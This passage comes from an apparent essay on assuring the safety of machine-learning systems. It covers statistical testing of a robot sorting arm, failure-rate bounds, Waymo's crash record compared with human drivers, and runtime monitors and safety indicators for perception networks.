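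Research on self-driving cars gives another reason for caution. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) reported that a learned search found significantly more violations than random search. But a replication, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), found no advantage over random testing after removing a confounding factor in how the original experiment handled collisions.

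More recent work tries to stop the search from returning to the same failures. *DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) alternates between making small changes to known dangerous scenes and jumping to unexplored regions when it stops finding enough new failures nearby. It reports an average improvement of 56% over earlier methods in generating critical scenarios for five decision-making programs. Such gains may not carry over to another machine, so a team testing the sorting arm should give random search the same number of simulations and compare the failures and the kinds of failure each method finds.

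### Why the failure rate in a search is not a likelihood

In a survey of simulation-based testing, Lee, Kochenderfer and their co-authors distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The searches above find failures. Adigun and colleagues also want to estimate the probability of failure by aggregating the test runs, and to enter that estimate in the risk model.

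Suppose a search on the sorting arm produces the following results (the figures are invented).

| Light | Simulations | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Lit | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 484 | 48% |

The total of 48% depends mostly on the search, which kept returning to dark scenes because it found violations there. If the real cell is dark only 0.1% of the time, the estimate becomes

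$$0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1%. If it is dark 10% of the time, the same simulations give 8.9%. The likelihood therefore depends on the operational profile, which engineers can't learn from the simulator.

Even the 1.1% is reliable only if the search sampled fairly *within* each group, which a guided search isn't designed to do. Perhaps half of the lit simulations used the fastest belt speed and all four violations occurred at that speed. If the real belt runs that fast only 1% of the time, the violation rate in good light is about 0.02%, and the overall estimate falls to about 0.1%. The real rate could also be much higher than 1.1% if the search included hardly any dark sleeves in good light.

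Camilli and colleagues propose estimating likelihood differently, with a search that would gradually concentrate on dangerous values of each feature. They would treat a wider range of such values as a sign of higher risk, but the width of a range doesn't show how often those values occur in the cell.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can concentrate on dangerous scenes and still estimate a real failure rate if they use *importance sampling*. They draw scenes from a distribution that favours danger, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

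$$\hat{P}(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, v_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a simulated scene, $p(x_i)$ is its probability in real operation, $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test, and $v_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the 1,000 scenes had come from a fixed distribution with 60% dark scenes and realistic conditions within each group, each violation in the dark would have a weight of 0.001 / 0.6, or about 0.0017, and each violation in good light would have a weight of 0.999 / 0.4, or about 2.5. The weighted total would be 10.8 violations in 1,000 runs, which again gives 1.1%.

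Little evidence supports that figure. After weighting, the four violations in good light contribute 93% of it and the 480 in the dark contribute little, so one more or one fewer violation in good light would change the estimate by almost a quarter.

Ordinary metaheuristic search doesn't supply these weights. A genetic algorithm creates each new scene from the worst earlier ones, so the probability of choosing a scene changes throughout the search, and engineers normally don't know $q(x_i)$. The algorithm may also never visit some dangerous regions, and weighting can't recover failures from scenes that nobody simulated. Bayesian optimisation, which Camilli and colleagues give as an example of importance sampling, uses a statistical model to decide where to test next, but it doesn't correct the results for that choice unless engineers add the weights.

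Search can still help if engineers keep it separate from the estimate of failure probability. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company DNV, describes a method with three stages. First, engineers use a statistical model of the simulator to guide tests towards the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They then define a fixed distribution that produces more scenes from the dangerous region. Finally, they draw new scenes from this distribution, weight the results, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

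The second stage mixes the targeted scenes with scenes from normal operation, in case the model has missed a dangerous region. If a share $\alpha$ of the tests is targeted, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With half the tests targeted, the limit is 2, which makes it harder for a single unexpected failure to dominate the estimate.

DNV applied the method to a car following another vehicle and to a drone that had to stay within a safe range of heights. In both cases, it gave tighter bounds than ordinary random testing. The bounds hold only if the simulator represents the machine well enough and the assumed operating conditions are right.

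### When the search finds nothing

A violation that engineers can reproduce is strong evidence that a hazard exists, at least in the simulated cell, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the hazard does not exist. Eight features with ten values each have 100 million combinations, and even 8,000 simulations would cover at most 0.008% of them. If the score varies smoothly, engineers can infer something about scenes that lie between the simulated ones, but a neural network can fail abruptly after a small change, such as a different sleeve colour.

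Planted flaws, like those Huck and colleagues used, can make a search that finds no real faults more informative. If engineers secretly add ten faults to the simulated cell and the search finds only three, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds all ten, they can be somewhat more confident that there are no others, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

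The simulator can also be wrong. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in a dissertation on testing autonomous robots, describes this "reality gap" as a primary obstacle to ensuring their safety. Simulations often fail to represent real conditions, which limits how well they reveal critical failures before deployment. A rendered sleeve may lack the creases and shadows that cause the network to make mistakes, or a simulated brake may always respond in 0.1 seconds when the real one wears and slows down. A simulator can also report failures that wouldn't happen in reality, which is less dangerous but wastes time. Lesage and Alexander's simulator had no model of physical forces, so it counted even the lightest touch as a collision.

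Engineers can measure part of this gap by rebuilding some simulated scenes in the real cell with a dummy hand. Felderer describes a similar check in an aircraft project at the German Aerospace Center, where engineers compared simulations with actual production and tests. The sample should include scenes that passed in the simulator, because repeating only the violations can expose false alarms but not missed hazards. If the simulated arm stops 0.3 metres from the hand and the real arm stops 0.1 metres away, any simulated pass with a margin of less than 0.2 metres is in doubt.

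## How much testing would a failure-rate claim need?

Engineers could avoid doubts about the simulator by running the real sorting cell and counting failures. If the arm has stopped for every hand so far, that is some evidence that it will stop for the next one, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

### Three divided by *n*

Suppose the arm fails to stop for a reaching hand with the same probability $p$ each time, and one reach has no bearing on the next. The probability of $n$ reaches without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible:

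$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 reaches without a failure, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is 0.1%. If $p$ were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 reaches would be less than 5%.

The same rule works for rates per hour. Performance level e requires a rate below one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and showing this takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 machine-years. Level d, the default for a protective stop, takes a tenth of that. A company with ten sorting cells, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need 60 years for level d and 600 for level e.

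These figures assume that no failures occur during the test. A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the required test time increases from 30 million hours to 47 million. Even an arm whose true rate is exactly one failure per 10 million hours has only a 5% chance of running for 30 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the claimed rate.

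*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, is the best-known application of this rule. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

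Driverless cars may need to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual target at 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, demonstrating the lower target would take 27.5 billion miles of driving without a death.

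Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* established this limit for software in 1993. Both papers address targets like the one for airliners, where catastrophic failures must be rarer than about one per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of getting through another $n$ hours is only about 50–50. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that even by that lenient standard, the airliner target takes about 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

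Butler and Finelli showed that having three teams write the software separately, and letting the three versions vote, does not avoid the testing problem. The versions' small failure rates multiply into a tiny combined rate only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that by testing would take about as many tests as before.

### What can spoil the count

The rule of three applies to one unchanged system, so the count restarts whenever engineers retrain the arm's network. If the company with ten cells retrains every month, each version gets about 4,200 hours, which supports a claim of no more than one dangerous failure per 1,400 hours. The sorting component in Bolzano learns during the shift, so it accumulates hardly any hours as an unchanged system. A company may have good reasons to think that a new version is no worse than the last, but they must come from evidence other than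 the hour count.

The tests must also resemble future use. Suppose the arm stops for all 3,000 reaches in a summer trial, and 30 of those were in dim light. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, but for dim light alone it is 3/30, or 10%. If 30% of reaches are in dim light in winter, the trial results can rule out only an overall failure rate above about 3%, which is thirty times the summer limit even though the network hasn't changed.

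Counting video frames instead of reaches makes a record look longer than it is. An hour of video at 20 frames a second has 72,000 frames, but at 2,000 reaches per eight-hour shift, it shows only 250 reaches. Those reaches aren't fully independent either if the same two people make all of them in the same overalls.

Finally, somebody has to notice each failure. If the network misses a hand while the arm is at the other end of the belt, nobody gets hurt and the miss may go unrecorded. If people notice only one dangerous failure in ten, the true limit is ten times the calculated one. A second sensor that records where hands are would help, as would routinely reporting near misses.

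### Adding what engineers already know

Before testing begins, aircraft makers have reviewed the design, checked the code against its specification and analysed the hazards, so they have reasons to believe that the software is free of dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with a test record.

Take the arm's conventional brake controller. Suppose that, before testing, engineers are 95% confident it has no dangerous fault. They can't say how often a fault would show itself if there were one, so the method uses whichever failure rate makes the prediction worst. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence and the controller has run $n$ hours without failing, the chance of a failure in the next $m$ hours is at most

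$$\max_{\lambda} \frac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}\,\left(1-e^{-\lambda m}\right)}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

A fault with a high rate $\lambda$ would probably have appeared in the test, and one with a very low rate probably won't appear in the next $m$ hours either, so the worst case is a rate in between. With $\theta = 0.95$ and $m = 10n$, the probability of failure in the next $m$ hours is highest, at 3.6%, for a fault that appears about once every $4n$ hours. This kind of result is behind Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that, with 95% initial confidence, $n$ clean hours make another $10n$ likely.

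They call their second idea bootstrapping. Confidence in a new product doesn't have to cover its whole service life on the first day. If the first year will bring 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin with. Each year without failures then provides evidence for the next year, which will bring more hours of operation.

The method greatly reduces the testing needed, but the engineers had most of their confidence at the start, and the record lowered the possible doubt only from 5% to 3.6%. If they had started with 50% confidence, the same record would leave up to a 40% chance of failure in the next $10n$ hours.

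So the inference depends on whether 95% is a fair starting point, and for the hand detector it isn't. Its developers know it misses some hands, because they have measured how many. They could weaken the belief from "no faults" to "a dangerous failure rate below some tiny value", but to defend that they would need to understand why the network works, and the weights don't show this. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suspect that systems with learned components may be ineligible for this kind of inference. Retraining is a further problem for bootstrapping, because the clean record comes from the network as it was before retraining.

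### Dividing up the operating domain

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split an image classifier's operating domain into small regions and estimate the failure rate in each. As in the earlier sum over good and dim light, the overall failure probability is the sum of $w_i p_i$ over all regions, where $p_i$ is the failure rate in region $i$ and the weights $w_i$ are the operational profile. To estimate each $p_i$, they assume that images very close to a labelled one should have the same label. A tester can make thousands of slight variations on one photograph of a hand and count how many the network misses, without anyone labelling them. They tried the method on standard image collections, a simulated underwater robot and a real ground vehicle.

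Splitting the domain does not by itself lower the $3/n$ limit. If no test in any region fails, the 95% limit on the overall rate is three times the largest value of $w_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of tests in region $i$. Even the best division of $n$ tests only reduces this to $3/n$. The saving in Dong, Zhao and colleagues' method comes from the assumption about nearby images, which lets one photograph stand for many tests. The variations all come from that photograph, so testing them gives no information about a black glove that appears in none of the originals.

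The division does protect against changing surroundings. In the summer trial, the company could have dimmed the lamps for half of its 3,000 reaches. With no failures, the overall limit would be at most 0.2% for *any* mix of bright and dim light. That is twice the summer figure, but it would still hold in December. If the company later measured how often the light was dim, it could recalculate the limit without new tests. The method works only for conditions that the company thought of.

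### Faster tests and lesser events

Accelerated testing leaves out the uneventful time. A test rig with a dummy hand could reach over the belt every five seconds, which makes 720 reaches an hour instead of 250. A simulator could be much faster. Thirty million hours of work contain 7.5 billion reaches, and a computer cluster simulating 1,000 a second would finish in about three months. The result would apply to the simulated cell, though, and the test would not include real wear on parts such as brake pads.

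Testers can also focus on situations that have proved deadly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is much faster than waiting for deadly situations to occur, but it covers only the crashes that people have, so it can't reveal deaths that the software would cause in situations a person would handle easily.

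A fourth way round the limit is to count frequent minor events in place of the rare serious one:

$$\text{rate of serious harm} = \text{rate of minor events} \times P(\text{serious harm} \mid \text{minor event})$$

If the arm enters the safety zone around a hand once a day, a few months of data give a good estimate of the near-miss rate. Estimating the injury rate also requires knowing what fraction of near misses cause injury. Data from other machines can provide an estimate, but the fraction may be higher or lower for a new machine, and measuring it directly means waiting for injuries. Near misses are therefore more useful for noticing that a machine is getting worse than for proving a very low injury rate. Driverless taxis now provide a test of how well this proxy works.

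### Waymo's miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes in general, corrects for the roughly one third that go unreported. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method Waymo follows.

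| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first three rows are based on plenty of data. The last is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to about 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

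By these figures, about 5.6% of human drivers' injury crashes are serious or fatal, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, more than three times the actual number. The proxy overestimated serious crashes here, but it may not do so for the next severity level up or for another company's cars.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison of Waymo with human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers judged case by case which crashes a reasonable person would have reported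 to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies met that standard. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The injury result is close to Waymo's own, which is reassuring because the two studies classified crashes differently.

### Are there enough miles to say anything about deaths?

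The total is now very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, sooner than some expected. When Waymo was providing about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. By September 2026 it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

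But the 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's cars have already been involved in fatal crashes. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, counts two in the first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this rate was worse than the national average of one death per 80 million miles.

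The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, objects that this mixes two kinds of count. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles driven, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000 miles. Human drivers are in a fatal crash about every 56 million miles by the second count, and Waymo was in one every 64 million. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles.

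None of these counts is conclusive. With two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, the 95% limits range from about six times better than human drivers to nearly three times worse. The Argument agrees that the deaths prove little, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it lacks the miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. Koopman estimates that one would need about 2 billion miles.

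More recent cases will be just as hard to classify. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of fatal crashes would include this one, although better driving software might have made no difference.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether injuries can serve as a proxy for deaths. The Argument says they can, because statisticians normally study a more common outcome when the one of interest is too rare to measure, and a car that hits far fewer pedestrians will very probably kill fewer. That inference seems reasonable enough for a city to rely on when deciding whether to admit the taxis. But a company that had to demonstrate a fatality rate could not yet do so from its mileage, because the rate would still be inferred from injuries.

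### Objections to the comparison

Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars are hard to compare with human driving in general because they mostly use streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. This is a good objection to Raifman's national average, but a weaker one to Waymo's own benchmark, which excludes freeways and covers the same areas where Waymo drives.

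Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty, so there is often no one inside to injure. That should lower the injury count, but airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by at least as much. Newer cars are also safer than the average car on the road, but Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which it had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

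The hardest objection is that the 271.3 million miles combine every software version that has carried passengers. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo answers that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for each, and that it uses separate tests to judge each release before deployment. Both points are fair, so the record shows how the company's cars have performed on average, while confidence in the current version depends on those tests and on Waymo's process for updates.

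Remote staff similarly complicate the mileage evidence, which reflects the cars and the staff together. The cars can ask people for help in confusing situations, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that anyone making a safety claim must state how much help the cars get. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance programme follows industry practice, but that finding doesn't show how many crashes the staff prevented.

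Critics can get the comparison wrong too. In July 2026, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a report suggesting that Waymo might have more serious crashes than New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. City Journal noticed that the report counted fractures and concussions as serious for vehicles in general, but counted only life-threatening injuries or those likely to cause lasting disability for these drivers, which makes them look safer. The researchers have since retracted the comparison, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026).

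### A robot built in small numbers

Few other machines that use machine learning will ever have a record like Waymo's. Suppose a manufacturer sells 20 identical sorting cells that each run 5,000 hours a year. After ten years without a dangerous failure or a change to the network, the cells would have run for a million hours in total. The upper limit on their dangerous failure rate would then be three per million hours, on the border between performance levels b and c. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's miles come to about 11 million hours. Even if those hours had been free of dangerous failures, they would support level d but not level e.

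The manufacturer also lacks a benchmark. Police record millions of crashes by human drivers, but nobody keeps comparable figures for people who sort blocks beside one another. Customers also rarely keep their cells identical. They move the lamp, speed up the belt or sort something else, and each change weakens the case for pooling their operating hours.

Testing can still support modest claims. The requirement derived earlier allows at most one run of five missed frames in 2 million reaches. Showing that it is met takes 6 million reaches without such a run, which the 20 cells would complete in about three months. But at 250 reaches an hour, this requirement allows one dangerous failure every 8,000 hours, while level d allows at most one every million hours, or one in 250 million reaches. Showing that level d is met takes 750 million failure-free reaches, or about 30 years of work from all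 20 cells.

A second sensor can reduce the testing the camera needs. If a pressure mat misses no more than one reach in 1,000, the camera can miss up to one in 250,000 and the pair will still reach level d. The cells could demonstrate that camera rate in less than two weeks. This calculation holds only if the mat and the camera fail independently, and Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because testing whether they ever fail together would again take the 750 million reaches. The manufacturer has to use the design to argue that the failures are independent. The mat responds to weight, so a dark sleeve at dusk does not affect it.

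## What can runtime monitors and operating data add?

If a laser scanner can stop the robot arm whenever a hand gets too close, without help from the camera, engineers do not have to show how rarely the neural network misses a hand. Many engineers therefore assign the safety function to a conventional device and use the learned component only to make the machine more productive.

### Leaving safety to a laser scanner

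*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes two factory cells where a laser scanner monitors two fields around the robot. The robot slows down when a person enters the outer field and stops when they enter the inner one. A camera and a neural network record where people walk but do not affect the robot's movements. After several shifts, software replays the recorded paths to find out how often people would have stopped the robot with other field sizes. A larger field allows the robot to move faster, but passers-by trigger the scanner more often. The software recommends the size that should waste the least time, and a safety engineer decides whether to adopt it. In one cell, the recommendation cut the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity in the two cells rose by 9% on average.

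If the network misjudges where people walk, the company gets a poor recommendation, but the scanner still stops the robot. Without that safeguard, the companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell.

With this design, the safety argument depends on the scanner and the brake, whose makers have failure records, and on keeping the learned component from interfering with them. It doesn't depend on how complete the training images are or how often the network misses a person. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) calls for an FMEA of failures that could disable both channels or spread from one to the other. Losing a shared power supply, for example, could disable both. The network could also defeat the scanner by moving the arm too fast, because the width of the scanner's field is based on a top speed for the arm. The scanner would then trigger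 too late, so the arm also needs a conventional speed limit.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, applies existing functional-safety standards to any learned component that has no effect on the safety function. It allows learning during operation only in this category, and the sorting component in Bolzano does learn during operation. Another category covers AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The sorting component would arguably belong in that category if what it learned kept sending the arm towards the worker's hands, because the scanner would have to stop the arm more often. The component would then have to finish learning before it entered service.

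The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will also cover conventional safety functions that protect people from a system that uses AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to its project page.

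### When a conventional device can't do the job

A scanner suits a robot that people mostly walk past, but the worker at the sorting arm reaches over the belt 2,000 times a shift. If every reach stopped the arm for five seconds, it would stand still for almost three hours of an eight-hour shift.

Some of these stops result from conservative calculations. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out that standard separation software assumes a person keeps moving at a constant velocity. They also use the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the robot arm will come while the arm brakes. This can avoid needless stops, but it makes the sensor that measures acceleration part of the safety function.

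In other machines, no conventional sensor can recognise the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a drone with a self-driving car. An ordinary navigation system can check that the drone stays inside its permitted airspace, whatever its learned controller does. A car has to recognise pedestrians, lanes and signs, and a simple system that brakes for obstacles protects against only some accidents. In tests they cite, the automatic emergency brakes of ordinary cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track.

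If a conventional backup exists but intervenes too roughly, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer in front of it, as in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system corrects the reactor before the emergency shutdown system has to act. In the sorting cell, the camera could slow the arm as a hand approached, and a light curtain close to the arm could stop it if the hand kept coming. The safety claim would depend on the light curtain. The camera would only have to keep the stops rare enough for people to tolerate, and a few weeks of operation could show whether it does.

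### Checking the network while it runs

When safety has to depend on a learned component, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate check that triggers a safe response. Monitors look for different signs of trouble:

- An *operating-domain monitor* compares the conditions with fixed limits. A light meter could slow the arm whenever the belt is darker than 100 lux.
- An *out-of-distribution detector*, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector, looks for input unlike the training data. It might reject the picture from a smeared lens.
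- An *uncertainty estimate* can come from several separately trained networks, which tend to disagree on difficult images. A single network's confidence score is less useful, because networks are often very confident when they are wrong.
- A *plausibility check* compares the output with what is physically possible. A hand in the middle of the belt can't vanish in a twentieth of a second, so if the network stops reporting it, the arm should stay still. This would prevent the premature restart when the arm hides a hand.

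Each monitor also needs a deadline, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) stresses, because an alarm is useless once the arm can no longer stop in time.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) measured how well monitors work on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error in 20% of 2,212 simulated images. An operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. An out-of-distribution detector checked brightness, saturation and two other image properties. A third monitor compared the network's internal activity with that seen during correct detections. The table converts the paper's results into shares of the images with and without network errors.

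| Monitor | Faulty images rejected | Sound images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activity | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues report that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors. However, two of the monitors do hardly better than random rejection, which would reject equal shares of faulty and sound images. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many sound images for use in safety-critical systems.

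Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch abnormal images, so the team also tested theirs on images they had degraded. The detector appropriately rejected every image that was heavily blurred, as if by an out-of-focus lens. With a moderate "frosted" blur, however, it rejected 16% of the faulty images and 22% of the sound ones.

A monitor can do better if engineers train it on the failure they care about. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict when a person detector will miss someone. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of a second, general-purpose vision network and rejects the image if the two don't match. They set it to reject 5% of safe images. In the images it accepted, the person detector found 84.5% of the people, up from 64.3% without the monitor. Three ordinary out-of-distribution detectors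 scored 52–54% on a measure of how well they separated safe from unsafe images, where guessing scores 50%.

In rain, snow and fog, the new monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to only 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that it also reaches 85% on unfamiliar kinds of image, but in their results it averages 34% across six such kinds, including sketches and tattoos.

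A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a machine that checks every frame, because at 20 frames a second it means about one false alarm per second. Waiting for several alarms in a row could avoid some needless stops but, like voting over several frames, would delay braking.

### When the network and its monitor fail together

Suppose the network misses a hand in 1 of every 1,000 reaches, and the monitor fails to notice 1% of those misses. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is

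$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000 reaches. Now suppose a tenth of the network's misses happen in conditions that always defeat the monitor too, such as a dark sleeve against a dark belt. The monitor still overlooks 1% of the other misses. The probability becomes

$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00011$$

or about 1 in 9,000. At 2,000 reaches a shift, an unnoticed miss would happen about every five shifts instead of every 50. Making the monitor perfect in all other conditions would improve the rate only to 1 in 10,000.

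Bloomfield and Rushby call it "naive" to multiply the two failure rates, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends that engineers justify a particular level of dependence. Engineers can estimate this dependence by testing the monitor on images that the network got wrong. If the monitor overlooks 109 of 1,000 recorded misses, the joint rate is the 1 in 9,000 above, without assuming independence. The estimate holds only if the recorded misses resemble future ones.

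It can also become invalid when engineers improve the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this with a simulated car driven by a neural network, where a separate monitor with a laser sensor could apply the emergency brake. They let successive versions of the network drive until they crashed, then replayed each trip with the brake enabled for the last two seconds to count the crashes the monitor would have prevented. Further training could make the monitor less effective, and could even make the car as a whole less safe while the network itself drove more safely.

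An invented example for the arm shows how this can happen.

| Misses per million reaches | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by glare (the monitor catches all) | 95 | 30 |
| Caused by black gloves (the monitor catches none) | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |
| Share the monitor catches | 95% | 75% |

The network now misses fewer than half as many hands as before, but the number missed by both the network and the monitor has doubled. Terrosi and colleagues used a primitive vehicle and an incompletely trained network, so their study shows that this effect can occur but not how common it is. It is still a good reason to retest the monitor with every new version of the network.

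### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

Once the cell is in use, operating data can show that a safety claim is no longer true. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators* for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. The claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, and may be false even if it doesn't.

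For the arm with a camera and a pressure mat, one claim was that the camera misses at most 1 reach in 250,000. A suitable indicator is the number of reaches that the mat registers but the camera misses. If the camera only just meets the claim, a million reaches should produce about four misses, and ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Ten per million is therefore a reasonable threshold, and 20 busy cells would record a million reaches in about two weeks. Somebody has to check the stored images, because the mat also registers workers who step on it without reaching.

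This is a *leading* indicator, since the mat stops the arm and engineers learn about the problem before anyone gets hurt. UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely only on *lagging* indicators such as injuries. But the indicator records nothing when the mat and the camera both miss a reach, so it can't show whether their failures are independent.

Engineers can also attach indicators to assumptions, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes. If the safety case assumes that 1% of scenes are dim, a light meter can show that the share has risen to 30% before missed detections accumulate. If an indicator shows that a claim has failed for no known reason, the cause may be a condition that nobody listed.

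A *dynamic assurance case* is one that engineers keep linked to such data and revise during operation. Revision is needed because, as Burton and McDermid note, an argument can lose its validity as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* also calls for continuous assurance instead of a single assessment. Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find out why an indicator has crossed its threshold and correct the system or the argument. Meanwhile, the company might slow the machines, restrict where they operate or take them all out of service.

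Ratiu and colleagues also warn that indicator data may arrive too late to prevent an accident, or that the indicators may not cover the claim that fails. They propose counting the accidents that no indicator predicted, which is a useful check but reveals a gap only after an accident has happened.

Companies may also be reluctant to reopen a safety case, regardless of any legal duty to report incidents. The partners in the laser-scanner trial hesitated to change a safety concept that had passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The trial's report cites a survey of German system integrators in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worth using to reassess a cell already in operation.

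### What evidence survives an update?

After engineers retrain the arm's network, they can keep evidence about the cell but have to replace most of the evidence about the network's behaviour.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
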